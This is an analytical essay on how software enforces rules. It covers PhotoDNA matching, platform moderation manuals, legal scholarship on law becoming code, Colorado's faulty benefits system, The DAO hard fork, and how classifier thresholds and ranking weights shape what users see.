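Matching works best when a copy is illegal regardless of who posts it or why. Microsoft (2009) announced PhotoDNA, which finds known photographs of child sexual abuse. Its researchers had built the software, and Hany Farid, a specialist in digital images at Dartmouth College, had developed it further. Microsoft gave it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for reports of such material.

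An ordinary digital fingerprint of a file changes completely if someone alters a single pixel, so it can't identify edited copies. PhotoDNA instead compares how pictures look. The software turns an image grey, shrinks it to 400 by 400 pixels (*Do You See What I See?*, 2022), lays a grid over it and calculates a number for each square. A resized or recoloured copy gives nearly the same numbers, and the software reports a match when the difference from a listed image is small enough.

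PhotoDNA is accurate on known copies because it only has to recognise an image that somebody at NCMEC has already looked at and judged illegal. It can't identify a person or an object in a picture. Content ID also recognises copies well, but a fingerprint match can't establish whether the critic may use the clip. An ordinary user, however, has no lawful reason to post an image that is on NCMEC's list, so a PhotoDNA match is almost enough to establish that the post is illegal.

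Matching misses new images until people have found and labelled them, as *Metadata-Based Detection of Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2020) notes, and operators have turned to classifiers to search for new ones. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024) reports that outsiders have worked out how PhotoDNA works, and that it is possible to disguise a listed image or make another image match it. A false match could put an innocent person under suspicion. The same study says it may be possible to partly reconstruct the pictures from the numbers PhotoDNA computes, which Microsoft says is impossible.

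US law requires operators to report these images once they know of them, but not to search for them. Nearly all search anyway. Of the organisations that *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* surveyed, only Apple, Quora and possibly the chat site Omegle did not scan uploads with software of this kind. So when a few people at NCMEC add an image to the list, users can no longer post it on most large platforms. Parliaments and courts define the offence, but the people who compile the list decide which pictures fall under it before any user acts, which in Kaplow's terms turns a standard into a rule.

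Hardly anyone can check the compilers' work, because operators receive numbers instead of pictures, and publishing the pictures would be a crime. The secrecy is necessary, but it makes a mistaken entry hard to discover. The compilers' legal status is also unclear. NCMEC is a private non-profit organisation, yet a federal appeals court held in 2016 that it counted as part of the government, or at least as its agent, when one of its analysts opened a suspect's email.

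This troubles few people when the list contains only what Microsoft calls the "worst of the worst" images of child abuse. The problem grows when operators use the technique for disputed categories. In December 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a shared list of fingerprints of terrorist images and videos. Governments disagree about who is a terrorist, and a video that recruits for an armed group can also serve as evidence of its crimes. Each company could decide for itself what to do about a match, but one company's wrong entry can affect all of them. The legal scholar Evelyn Douek warned in *The Rise of Content Cartels* (2020) that such cooperation lets a few companies set limits on speech together, with little outside scrutiny.

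### Manuals for human reviewers

Operators could not use a list of fingerprints of known material to judge whether a new post was hateful or a new photograph obscene, so until well into the 2010s they left such decisions mostly to people. For *The New Governors* (2018), the American law professor Kate Klonick interviewed people who had written and applied the early rules at Facebook, YouTube and Twitter, and she described what they had built as a private legal system.

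In 2009 Facebook's reviewers worked from about a page of instructions, which listed things to delete, including Hitler and naked people. They were also to take down anything else that made them feel bad. This worked for a dozen colleagues in one office because they had roughly the same sense of what was disgusting, which thousands of contractors on several continents could not be expected to share. Dave Willner, who worked on the team, replaced the page with a document of some 15,000 words. Klonick explains the change by the growing volume of posts, the spread of users across many countries and the hiring of reviewers from very different backgrounds.

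In 2012, a worker for one of Facebook's contractors leaked a version of the manual to the website Gawker. It shows how the company turned open-ended standards into precise rules. Reviewers judged a violent picture by what they could see in it, rather than by whether it seemed too graphic. Deep wounds and a lot of blood could stay, but exposed internal organs could not. For breastfeeding, they checked whether a nipple was showing. Two strangers could apply such instructions in seconds and agree, but the same instructions meant removing a harmless photograph of a nursing mother and leaving up a cruel one that showed no blood. People still had to read and apply the manual, but Facebook had already broken judgements into yes-or-no conditions, much as a programmer has to.

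Klonick compares the reviewers to judges because they applied written rules to facts and reasoned from earlier examples. Contractors handled most posts, supervisors took the urgent or difficult ones, and lawyers and policy staff at headquarters settled the hardest cases and changed the rules. But the public could read only a short summary of those rules. A Facebook user could appeal if the company closed her account, but not if it deleted a single post. Facebook changed both practices in 2018.

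Senior managers made the exceptions to the rules. In September 2016 Facebook deleted a Norwegian writer's post of the famous photograph of a naked Vietnamese girl fleeing a napalm attack, because its rules forbade pictures of naked children. It then deleted the same photograph when Norway's prime minister posted it, but restored the picture after an international outcry. A user without such prominent support would have had little chance of getting the decision reversed.

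### Governing, editing or running a business

During that dispute Espen Egil Hansen, editor of the Norwegian newspaper *Aftenposten*, called Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, "the world's most powerful editor". Klonick thinks "governor" fits better. Operators have a central body that makes rules, staff who apply them and procedures for enforcing them, and their rules change under pressure from the people they cover. Unlike a newspaper editor, who chooses each article before it appears, an operator publishes nearly everything and removes some of it later.

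Lawyers for the operators have preferred the comparison with editors, because the US constitution protects an editor's choices from the state. In 2012 Eugene Volokh and Donald Falk made this argument for search engines in a paper that Google had commissioned. Two years later a federal court in New York accepted it in a case against the search engine Baidu. Writers who supported democracy in China had sued Baidu for leaving their work out of its results, and the court dismissed the case because it regarded the selection as an editorial judgement.

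Others say that operators merely run businesses, like a restaurant that can require a jacket and throw out a rude guest without anyone calling it a government. Klonick's own evidence partly supports this. She found that the companies moderated because they believed in free speech and felt some responsibility to the public, but also because users who encounter abuse leave, which reduces advertising revenue. These motives explain why operators make rules, but not how the rules affect the people under them. A restaurant guest can eat elsewhere, but as EFF observed, a musician whose audience is on YouTube mostly can't go elsewhere.

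The comparison with editing suits only some of the software. Ranking posts is something like choosing a front page. But Content ID determines who gets the money from a video, and a PhotoDNA match can lead to a report to the authorities, neither of which is much like an editor's work. A closer parallel would be the private rules of a company town, where the company owns the streets as well as the shops. American courts have sometimes treated such a town as if it were the state.

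Klonick did not want courts to hold platforms to the constitutional free speech rules that bind the US government. Those rules protect most offensive speech, so an operator bound by them could no longer remove much of the abuse that drives users away. She wanted operators to remain free to moderate but to be accountable to users for how they did it.

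## 2016 and 2017: De Filippi and Hassan on law becoming code

Klonick had shown companies building something like a legal system of their own. Primavera De Filippi, a researcher at France's CNRS research organisation, and Samer Hassan, who teaches at the Complutense University of Madrid and has built software for online communities, looked at movement in the opposite direction. They asked what happens to law as more of it takes the form of software. In *Blockchain Technology as a Regulatory Technology*, published in the online journal First Monday (volume 21, number 12) in December 2016, they describe a shift from code that has the effect of law to law that people define as code. A year later they restated the argument in three pages and extended it to machine learning.

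### Four phases

De Filippi and Hassan divide the meeting of law and computing into four phases.

| Phase | What changes | Their examples |
|---|---|---|
| Digitised information | Statutes and judgments move from paper into databases | Online legal collections, at first for a fee and now mostly free |
| Automated decisions | Programs apply a body of rules to a case, or help an official to do so | Software for tax, accounting and credit scores |
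| Regulation by code | Software enforces legal rules directly, and companies add technical rules of their own | Copy protection (DRM) |
| Law drafted as code | People write the rule itself as software | Smart contracts |

De Filippi and Hassan thought the drafting of law as code was only beginning in 2016. The earlier phases continue alongside it, since lawyers still use the databases and tax offices still use the programs. One difference between the phases is what happens when the software and the written law disagree. If a tax program gets a deduction wrong, the taxpayer can point to the statute, which prevails. If a disc's copy protection stops a critic from lawfully quoting a clip, she can point to the statute too, but she still can't get the clip. If the program is the only version of the rule, she has no written law to cite.

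The 2016 paper also amends Lessig's account of architecture, which grouped natural obstacles with man-made ones. De Filippi and Hassan object that although water limits where people can walk and a bench can be shaped to keep them from sleeping on it, only the bench is the result of a choice. Like Grimmelmann, they stress how easily programmers can shape code, and they add that copying it costs nothing. The effects of code are harder to control, since people may adopt a program for purposes its designers never had in mind.

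Some rules in code have no connection with any statute. For example, many file-sharing programs make users upload files before they can download more. The programmers wanted people to cooperate, so they made cooperation a condition of using the network.

### From a hardship clause to a program

The two papers argue in four steps, which a Florida welfare rule helps illustrate. The state limited how long people could draw cash assistance but allowed more time in cases of "hardship". Danielle Citron's *Technological Due Process*, a 2008 study of government software that Hassan and De Filippi cite, explains how Florida applied the clause. A caseworker interviewed the applicant by telephone, decided whether her circumstances counted as hardship and entered the answer into the state's computer system.

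The first change is that rules are enforced before an act instead of after it. An office that works on paper may pay someone for too long and then have to recover the money, whereas a program stops paying on the day the payment period ends.

Software can compare dates, but it can't judge hardship, so somebody has to translate the rule. To drop the telephone interview, the state would need to define hardship in terms a program can check, such as rent above half of the family's income. Whoever sets that threshold interprets the law for every family in Florida. A judge would interpret it one family at a time and give reasons in public, whereas an engineer may set the threshold in an afternoon, perhaps without realizing that this is interpretation.

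Once an agency knows that its rules will run on a computer, drafters have a reason to write rules that are easy to automate, such as "rent above half of income" rather than "hardship", which requires staff. Citron warned that agencies might come to prefer simple questions and answers even where they had strong reasons for a more nuanced policy. In her Massachusetts example, a coordinator of legal services said that computer specialists had talked officials out of benefits policies that would have been difficult and expensive to automate.

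At the last step, the written rule disappears and the program both sets and enforces the terms. De Filippi and Hassan found this in smart contracts, which a blockchain carries out even if they aren't based on any legal provision or agreement in words.

The steps are less closely linked than the slogan implies. Florida automated its payments but kept a person to handle the hardship clause, so an agency can stop after the first step. The Massachusetts example shows that drafters can feel the pressure, but it is one person's account of one state. Machine-friendly rules don't lead directly to smart contracts, because an agency still publishes those rules in words, and a court can hold the software to those words. Private parties who write a smart contract start without a statute.

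### Three things the slogan can mean

"Law is code" covers at least three situations, which differ in who writes the code and what anyone can do when it goes wrong.

| Meaning | Who writes the code | Example | If the code goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statutes written as code | A parliament or a government agency | A benefits rule that the state issues as a program | A court can order the state to correct it |
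| Private code in place of a contract | The parties, or a programmer they rely on | A smart contract that pays out on a set date | A court can order compensation but can't stop the program |
| Operators' values built into software | A company | Plaza's factor of 0.1 for links to Lantern | The company can change it at any time |

Most of the evidence in the 2016 paper concerns private code used in place of contracts. De Filippi and Hassan acknowledge that most smart contracts have no direct connection with a legal contract and say that such programs can "emulate, or at least simulate" what contracts do. Yet in the same passage they describe this as turning law into code. A contract binds only the people who signed it, unlike a statute, which binds everyone, so we could learn little from the spread of smart contracts about whether parliaments were going to legislate in software.

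The 2017 paper gives two American examples from government, the No Fly List and algorithms that help judges decide on jail sentences or parole. Hassan and De Filippi describe the list as data mining that predicts who might threaten national security. They cite Citron, but she describes it differently. Software compared passengers' names with a list, and when it found a match, an airline employee or an official decided whether to pass it on to the Terrorist Screening Center, whose staff then judged whether the traveller was dangerous. A separate program, the Automated Targeting System, made predictions by giving international travellers risk scores that they could not see. Officials used both programs to help them apply powers they already had, so neither program was law in the form of code.

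Operators' values in software are the oldest of the three, since Reidenberg and Lessig wrote about them in the 1990s. By 2017 they affected more people. Besides Facebook's users, Hassan and De Filippi counted 1 billion on YouTube and 700 million on Instagram. The new slogan therefore adds little to "code is law" as a description of platforms. It makes a new claim only about statutes and contracts, and governments wrote most of their statutes for machines after 2017.

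### Nine hundred wrong rules in Colorado

The best test of the translation step came from the Colorado Benefits Management System, a program that helped determine who could get food stamps and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Citron found that programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into it between September 2004 and April 2007.

| Benefit | What the law provided | What the software did |
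|---|---|---|
| Medicaid | Women with breast or cervical cancer could qualify without the income and asset limits in the program | It refused patients who were over those limits |
| Medicaid | Pregnant women could qualify | It refused some because they were not in an approved facility |
| Food stamps | A drug conviction mattered only if a court had found misuse of food stamps | It cut off people with past drug problems |
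| Food stamps | A telephone bill counted as a household expense | It ignored the bill |
| Food stamps | Students had to work at least 20 hours a week | It paid students who did not |

The last row shows that the state was not just using the software to save money. Some errors favored applicants and others hurt them, and the federal government claimed back nearly $11 million in food stamps that Colorado should not have issued. Citron puts the number of wrong decisions and calculations in the hundreds of thousands. That is consistent with a press report she cites of up to 11,000 errors a month, a rate that would produce more than 300,000 over the period. In the state auditor's samples, 72 percent of food stamp applications and 41 percent of Medicaid cases had at least one error, though staff who entered the data may have caused some of them.

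The programmers mostly seem not to have known that they had the power to interpret the law. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020), a later article on the same kind of software, attributes such errors to mistake or inattention more often than to design. This qualifies the argument about engineers' power, but it isn't comforting, because unintended rules can bypass public notice. If an official had decided to impose an income limit on cancer patients, the agency would normally have had to announce the change and hear objections. In Colorado nobody decided to impose the limit, so nobody announced it, and patients learned of it when the state refused them.

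The software recommended each decision, and a caseworker was supposed to check it before issuing it. The wrong rules were applied anyway. Citron argues that appeals are a weak remedy too, because hearing officers tend to assume that a computer is right and because Colorado's system kept no record of the facts and rules behind each result. Correction was slow even when an error was public. In May 2005 a Denver newspaper reported on the trouble women with cancer were having, but the state did not remove the limits until March 2007. Meanwhile, caseworkers typed in fictitious data to make the program produce lawful results.

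A form can exclude people even when no rule behind it is wrong. In 2005 people in Florida could apply for public assistance only online, and the form had no option for a relative applying on behalf of a child, though state law entitled such relatives to apply. No caseworker had refused them, but caseworkers couldn't help because the relatives could not start an application. Florida settled a lawsuit over the form and changed it. New York's menu for food stamps left out one category of abused immigrants until a court ordered the city to fix it.

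An error in how a program applies the law harms applicants across the state until someone fixes it, while a caseworker who misreads the law harms only the people on her list. Supporters of automation fairly point out that caseworkers also bend the rules, and Citron accepts that front-line staff make their own policy when the official rules are unclear. A program treats every applicant the same way and costs less. Florida cut the staff of the department concerned by 43 percent after automating.

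The Colorado case supports the claim that translating law into code changes the rules, but it is evidence against the claim that law had become code. Lawyers could call 900 rules incorrect only because they could compare them with a text outside the software. When the software differed from the text, the state had to change the software, though it did so slowly.

### Rules that a program learns

Part of the 2017 paper discusses machine learning as a way around the translation problem. A programmer gives the software many past cases, and it learns which features go with which result, so nobody writes out the conditions. Hassan and De Filippi thought this could bring some of the flexibility of natural language back into code, because such a system can keep adjusting its rules to the circumstances they are meant to cover.

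To apply this idea to Florida's hardship clause, the state would feed a program the records of earlier interviews, each with the caseworker's answer. The program would then estimate how likely a caseworker would have been to find hardship for a new applicant, and nobody would need to decide whether rent amounts to hardship at one half of income or at one third. The model would be flexible, since it could weigh rent, illness and the number of children together, as a caseworker does. But it would learn the caseworkers' prejudices along with their judgement. Hassan and De Filippi stress this danger and cite press criticism of racial bias in Google's image search.

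Learned rules are also harder to correct. Colorado's programmers kept tables of the conditions they had written and notes on each repair, which let Citron count the errors. A learned model may have no such table. *Evaluation as Due Process*, by Ho, Martin and colleagues, reports that one understaffed American state agency said its benefits system had "taught itself" all of the state's eligibility rules. If so, an auditor could not find a mistaken rule by reading the code, and would have to run test cases through the system and compare the answers with the law.

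Hassan and De Filippi worry more about equality before the law. A system that keeps learning also keeps changing its rules, so people may struggle to understand or question them. If it also adapts the rules to each person's profile, two people who do the same thing may face different rules, and the authors fear that the principle of one law for all "might be forever lost".

The law also treats people differently. Someone on a high income pays a higher rate of tax, and a family in hardship gets more months of assistance than its neighbours, but everyone lives under the same tax schedule and the same hardship clause. One could argue that a model is equal in the same sense, because it runs the same calculation on every person's data. But a taxpayer can look up the schedule to see why her neighbour pays less, and she knows that legislators chose income as the ground for the difference and had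 to defend that choice. The subject of a model has no such schedule to consult, and the model may use any feature that improves its predictions, including some that no legislature would dare to write down. So the danger that Hassan and De Filippi saw seems to come less from tailoring itself than from tailoring on grounds that nobody has published or justified. Their warning was about public law, and in 2017 it was still a forecast. Social media feeds already fit the description, although no operator had ever promised its users equality.

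### Smart contracts and the theft from The DAO

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers, called nodes, keep in common. Each node holds a copy and rejects new entries that break the network's shared rules. Nobody can change an old entry unnoticed, because the other copies would no longer match it. Some blockchains, most famously Ethereum, also store programs called smart contracts. Every node runs the same program on the same input and gets the same result. De Filippi and Hassan based much of their argument on smart contracts.

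Suppose a couple hire a photographer for their wedding on 30 May and put her fee into a smart contract that will pay her on 1 June unless they cancel by 25 May. She need not worry that they won't pay, since the program already holds the money. But it will pay her even if she doesn't turn up, because turning up isn't one of its conditions. Lessig had already complained that software skips the questions a judge would ask about a contract. De Filippi, Mannan and Reijers (2024), in *Blockchain Technology and the Rule of Code*, add several more, including what the parties intended, whether there was fraud and whether the contract's purpose was lawful.

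The couple could still sue, but their judgment might be hard to enforce, because no official can take money out of a smart contract unless the code allows it. Blockchain users also appear under addresses instead of names. In a 2022 case the High Court of Singapore could not identify the people who had allegedly stolen cryptocurrency, so it ordered the exchanges where they might sell it to freeze the assets.

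Smart contracts differ from platforms mainly in who can change the rules. Plaza's managers can raise or lower the factor on links to Lantern this afternoon without asking anybody, and users can accept the change or leave. But nobody, including its author, can alter a smart contract alone unless its code gives them that right. The inflexibility that Samuelson and Grimmelmann found in copy protection is therefore worse in smart contracts, because a film studio could at least issue a new player.

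The DAO tested this in 2016. It was an investment fund that existed as a smart contract on Ethereum, with no board and no managers (the name stands for "decentralised autonomous organisation"). In less than a month it raised more than $150 million in ether, Ethereum's currency. But the program sent out an investor's ether before reducing the balance in her account, and an attacker used this flaw to withdraw the same money repeatedly. The attacker took about a third of the fund, though the program had done exactly what its code prescribed.

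Fortune (2016) observed that no authority could return the money. A group of friendly hackers calling themselves Robin Hood tried to steal it back and partly succeeded. The remaining option was a "hard fork", a change to Ethereum's own rules that takes effect only on the nodes whose owners install it. On 15 July the developer Jeffrey Wilcke wrote in *To fork or not to fork* (2016) that neither the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the network's development, nor any other single body could make such a decision, and that no decision would be the right one. The fork went ahead five days later.

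Accounts of the fork differ on what it did and how much ether it took from the attacker. Fortune called it a full rollback that took about 12 million ether out of the hackers' accounts. In *Hard Fork Completed*, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2016) gives the same total but says it came from both the attacker's contract and the one where the rescuers held the ether they had saved. The attacker's share would have been a third, or roughly 4 million. The fork also did not rewind the ledger. According to the Ethereum Foundation's technical specification, *ethereum.forks.dao_fork*, the new software moved ether from a list of accounts into a recovery contract at block 1,920,000. The theft stayed in the record, other people's payments stood, and investors could collect their ether from the new contract.

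Roughly 85 percent of miners, the operators whose machines added new entries to the ledger, were on the forked chain when the change was made. Others refused and kept the old chain going, where the theft still counted. They argued that anyone who put money into The DAO had agreed to a program, that the attacker had stayed within its rules, and that a ledger people can override after a bad loss is not the unchangeable one they had signed up for. Fortune also reported complaints about conflicts of interest. De Filippi and colleagues concede that the attack may have been legal under the code's rules, but think it lacked legitimacy because it disregarded the investors' property.

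Nobody could reverse the theft alone, but the power to reverse it was far from evenly spread. Fortune reported that Ethereum's developers lobbied for the fork. Buterin (2016) explained in *Onward from the Hard Fork* that the Ethereum Foundation afterwards put its resources behind the forked chain, citing among other things a poll called Carbonvote, which weighted votes by holdings of ether. This looks more like a small political community hurriedly changing its constitution than a machine carrying out its terms. It is poor evidence that law had become code. When the code produced a result that most of the participants thought unjust, they asked what the investors had intended, as a court would have done, and changed the code.

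De Filippi and colleagues think this incident may be the only one that properly illustrates the problem of a smart contract going wrong in this way. The people who lose money to a faulty contract are usually too few, or lose too little, to persuade a whole network to fork. The photographer's clients could not do that, so the program's result would stand. In that narrower sense, private code can take the place of contract law.

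In July 2017 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) published the findings of its investigation into The DAO. It warned that American securities law could apply to offers by such "virtual" organisations, depending on the economic facts, whatever technology or terminology they used. The organisers' preference for code had not put the fund outside the law, but it had made it harder to say who was responsible for the fund.

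### The rule of code

By 2024 De Filippi had developed the contrast between platforms and blockchains into a theory with the legal and social scholars Morshed Mannan of Edinburgh and Wessel Reijers of Paderborn. They apply a distinction from constitutional theory to software. Under the rule of law, a government must obey the laws it makes, whereas under rule by law, a ruler uses laws to control everyone else but is not bound by them.

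| | The rule-maker stands above the rules | The rules bind everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Rule by law | Rule of law |
| Code | Rule by code: most online platforms | Rule of code: public blockchains |

Platforms belong on the left because the operator writes the code and can depart from it. Plaza could exempt its owners' accounts from the ban on links to Lantern, and outsiders might not know. Even on Wikipedia, which volunteers govern fairly democratically, whoever controls the servers can make the final decision on technical rules. According to De Filippi and colleagues, nobody has that power on a public blockchain. Developers influence new rules and miners influence whether they are adopted, but the network rejects an invalid transaction no matter who sends it.

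They find that blockchain rules meet many of the formal requirements that lawyers set for the rule of law. Anyone can look the rules up, they apply only to the future, they apply to all alike, and they seldom change. Plaza's ranking factor fails on these points. But the authors acknowledge that a network can apply an unjust rule with perfect consistency. Reading code also takes skills that reading statutes does not, and The DAO's investors paid even though they could have inspected the flaw first.

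A stronger objection is that small groups control many blockchain systems. A few pools of miners controlled most of the computing power behind Bitcoin and, until September 2022, Ethereum. In many organisations like The DAO, a few large token-holders dominate the votes. In others, a handful of people hold keys that let them jointly replace the program. De Filippi and colleagues answer that even these people can act only through a procedure that the code laid down in advance. That is true, but the procedure protects users little if it lets five key-holders change anything they like. Users of such a system are in nearly the same position as users of Plaza, except that they can see the change when it happens.

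Most people also reach blockchain programs through ordinary websites, whose owners decide what to display. Tornado Cash, a set of smart contracts that mixes many users' cryptocurrency so that outsiders can't easily trace who paid whom, shows how much a state can achieve by acting on such people. In August 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on it, saying that North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money. Americans could no longer legally deal with the contracts. The website went down, the software disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub, police arrested a developer and American prosecutors charged two founders. The contracts kept running, and users deposited more than $1.9 billion in them in the first half of 2024, while the sanctions were in force.

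De Filippi and colleagues see here two legal orders that coexist and compete. They compare blockchain networks with multinational companies, whose staff also treat internal rules as binding. Critics such as the legal scholar Edmund Schuster reply that ruling always requires a hierarchy, so state law should prevail. The comparison with companies proves more than De Filippi and colleagues need, because it implies that Plaza and any large employer also have legal orders. It also leaves open which order should give way when they conflict.

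They suggest two approaches for governments. One is to place legal duties on the people who operate a network or the services around it, to force them to change the code. The other is to use legal pressure to influence the norms of the community, which decides whether to accept a change, as Ethereum's did in 2016. Governments can regulate platforms more directly. De Filippi and colleagues think that the operators' wide discretion over their users threatens the rule of law, but the same concentration of power means that a government can regulate a single company, which can change the software when a court or a statute requires it.

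## 2017 to 2022: scores that remove posts or reduce their reach

Hassan and De Filippi expected machine learning to help software apply open-ended standards, and platform operators were already trying it. Matching can't catch a new insult or threat, so operators trained classifiers, models that learn from examples and score how likely each new post is to belong to a category such as hate speech. The software acts only on posts that score above a threshold the operator chooses.

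### From a score to a removal

Suppose Plaza bans abuse. Its reviewers have already judged 100,000 old posts under the company's manual, and its engineers use those judgements as training labels, the answers that a classifier learns to reproduce. The classifier learns which combinations of words are associated with removal and gives every new post a score between 0 and 1. If the engineers set the threshold at 0.8, the software removes every post that scores higher.

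A classifier's score measures how closely a post resembles those that reviewers removed, which is only an approximate measure of how abusive it is. If the reviewers were too quick to remove posts in a dialect they half understood, the classifier will score similar posts too high. A woman who quotes an insult to complain about it may also get a high score, because her post contains the same words as the man's original message.

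Suppose users publish 1,000,000 posts a day and 5,000 of them are abusive. Plaza can choose between two thresholds for the same classifier.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive posts the software detects | 90 percent | 60 percent |
| Innocent posts it flags by mistake | 1 percent | 0.1 percent |
| Abusive posts removed | 4,500 | 3,000 |
| Abusive posts left up | 500 | 2,000 |
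| Innocent posts removed | 9,950 | 995 |

At the lower threshold, the software removes only 1 percent of innocent posts, but because innocent posts outnumber abusive ones by 199 to 1, they make up more than two thirds of the posts it removes. At the higher threshold, only a quarter of the removed posts are innocent, but four times as many abusive posts stay up.

Moving from Plaza's higher threshold to its lower one removes 1,500 more abusive posts and 8,955 more innocent ones, about six innocent posts for each abusive one. Whoever picks the lower threshold has decided that leaving up an abusive post is at least six times as bad as removing an innocent one. That may be sensible for threats of violence and absurd for mild rudeness, so Plaza's engineers can't tell which setting is better by studying the classifier.

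Courts make a similar choice when they set a standard of proof. The English jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer, whereas at the lower threshold Plaza removes two posts that follow the rules for every one that breaks them. Losing a post is much milder than going to prison, so Plaza need not adopt Blackstone's ratio. But judges and legislators settled the standard of proof in public, while Plaza's threshold is a number in a settings file that an engineer can change without altering the published rule. Bekavac and Mayer point out that X omitted its thresholds when it released its code.

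Plaza could also use both thresholds. The software would remove the 3,995 posts above the higher one and send the 10,455 posts between the two to reviewers. If a reviewer can judge 500 posts a day, this rule alone would require 21 reviewers every day.

### Spring 2020, when the reviewers went home

In March 2020 the coronavirus pandemic closed the offices where reviewers worked, and many reviewers could not look at users' private material from home. Facebook, YouTube and Twitter announced that they would rely more on software and would make more mistakes. The companies had to either remove or leave up posts they would otherwise have sent to reviewers. YouTube's and Facebook's quarterly enforcement reports show the results.

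| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos YouTube removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Removals that uploaders appealed | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Appealed videos that YouTube restored | 25 percent | 50 percent |
| Hate speech posts Facebook acted on | 9.6 million | 22.5 million |
| Suicide and self-injury posts Facebook acted on | 1.7 million | 911,000 |

YouTube mostly chose to remove videos. It said it had accepted lower accuracy in sensitive areas, such as child safety and violent extremism, to catch more violations. Removals nearly doubled, and the number of videos it later restored almost quadrupled, from about 41,000 to about 160,000. So a larger share of the additional removals were mistakes, as one would expect from a lower threshold.

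It is hard to tell how many more videos were removed by mistake because, as with Content ID, a low rate of complaints doesn't show that the software was right. Restored videos made up only 1.4 percent of removals, but fewer than 3 percent of removals were appealed, and the rest may include many errors. Uploaders also had less reason to appeal because YouTube had said it would mostly not give strikes for videos that no person had reviewed.

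Facebook removed more hate speech but acted on barely half as many suicide and self-injury posts as before, a category where it depended heavily on people. It attributed the rise in hate speech removals to better detection in several languages, so the lack of reviewers may explain little of that increase. Facebook could not always offer appeals that spring either, so its figures are a poor guide to its mistakes. In September 2020 YouTube told the Financial Times that it was handing more decisions back to people.

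### The ranking formula

A classifier judges posts one at a time, while ranking sets them against each other. The software predicts, as X's does, how likely a user is to react to a post in each of several ways. It then multiplies each chance by a weight and adds up the results:

score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a comment × chance of a comment) + …

The chances come from data about past behaviour, but managers choose the weights. Gizmodo published leaked Facebook documents on ranking and describes them as a record of years of attempts to assign emotional value to every swipe and click.

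Facebook made its best-known change to the weights in January 2018. Mosseri (2018), then head of the News Feed, announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* that the software would prioritize posts that spark conversations and "meaningful interactions" between people. Internally, the company measured this with a points scale, which CNN later reported from a leaked note on the first half of 2018.

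| Reaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment counted as significant if it had about five or more different words. The company could then multiply the total by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

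Take two posts by the same friend, and suppose the software applied these points to its predictions. One post shows the friend's new dog, and the other calls for the town library to close. The models predict the following for a certain user:

| | Like | Emoji | Comment | Score if a comment counts 30 | Score if a comment counts 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 40 percent | 4 percent | 1 percent | 0.90 | 0.65 |
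| Library | 10 percent | 4 percent | 6 percent | 2.10 | 0.60 |

With Facebook's weight for comments, the library post ranks first, though the user is four times as likely to like the dog post. If a comment counted for 5 points, the dog post would rank first, with no change in the user or the friend. Some operators chose steeper weights. In Twitter's 2023 documentation, a reply that the post's author engaged with counted 150 times as much as a like.

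A formula like this favours posts that start arguments, because people who disagree write comments. The Wall Street Journal (2021) reported that Jonah Peretti, the head of the media company BuzzFeed, complained about this to Facebook by email in 2018. BuzzFeed's post "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. Its news videos and articles about animals had trouble reaching people. If every comment was long enough to count as significant and no share had added text, the post would have earned 545,000 points, the same as 545,000 likes.

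Emoji reactions drew more debate than comments, though they carried less weight. From 2017 Facebook gave "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry" five times the weight of a like, according to Merril and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*. A staff member had warned that this could favour "controversial" posts over "agreeable" ones, as The Week reported in *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that all the emojis had the same weight and that people used "love" some 25 to 30 times as often as "angry". That is a fair correction to the headline, but the worry remains because a post that made people angry still gained an advantage over one they merely liked.

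Users could not have guessed that clicking the angry face on posts they disliked, as Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, had encouraged them to do, raised those posts in other people's feeds. Staff proposed lowering the weight in 2019, but the company dropped the idea at the last moment and waited until 2020 to cut emojis to one and a half times the weight of a like, according to The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show*. It later cut the angry face's weight to zero.

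Facebook also adjusted its ranking score by removing the term for predicted reshares from posts that its classifiers recognised as being about civic matters or health. In an undated internal post, staff proposed removing it for all posts. They cited proven effects on misinformation and the civic classifier's low coverage in many "At-Risk countries". A false rumour about an election in one of those countries could have kept its reshare bonus because the software failed to recognise it as political. The staff planned to check how the change affected misinformation and growth.

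### Demotion and the posts just below the line

In a note published in November 2018, Zuckerberg wrote that wherever Facebook drew the line on what it allowed, people engaged more with posts as they came closer to that line. He proposed to reverse this pattern by showing such "borderline" posts to fewer people the closer they came to breaking the rules. Under this approach, the software removes posts that a classifier scores above a threshold and reduces the reach of posts below it in proportion to their scores.

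YouTube announced a similar policy in January 2019 for videos such as those promoting phony miracle cures or claiming that the earth is flat. The videos stayed on the site, and people could still search for them, but the software recommended them less. YouTube reported that by the end of the year Americans were spending 70 percent less time watching such videos through recommendations from channels they did not subscribe to.

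Demotion is tempting for an operator because mistakes seem to matter less. Instead of paying 21 reviewers, Plaza could demote the 10,455 posts between its two thresholds. The 8,955 innocent authors affected would keep their posts but lose most of their readers, and few would complain because few would notice. Without those complaints, Plaza would lose one of the main ways an operator finds out that its classifier is wrong. YouTube learned how poor some of its 2020 removals had been because uploaders protested.

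The effect of a demotion depends on the post's original score. According to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, Facebook's formula had more than 10,000 variables by the time of the leaks, and the average post scored a few hundred points while some reached a billion. Halving the score pushes an average post well down the feed, but a post with a billion points still has 500 million and hardly moves. This kind of penalty therefore fails against the posts that spread most widely.

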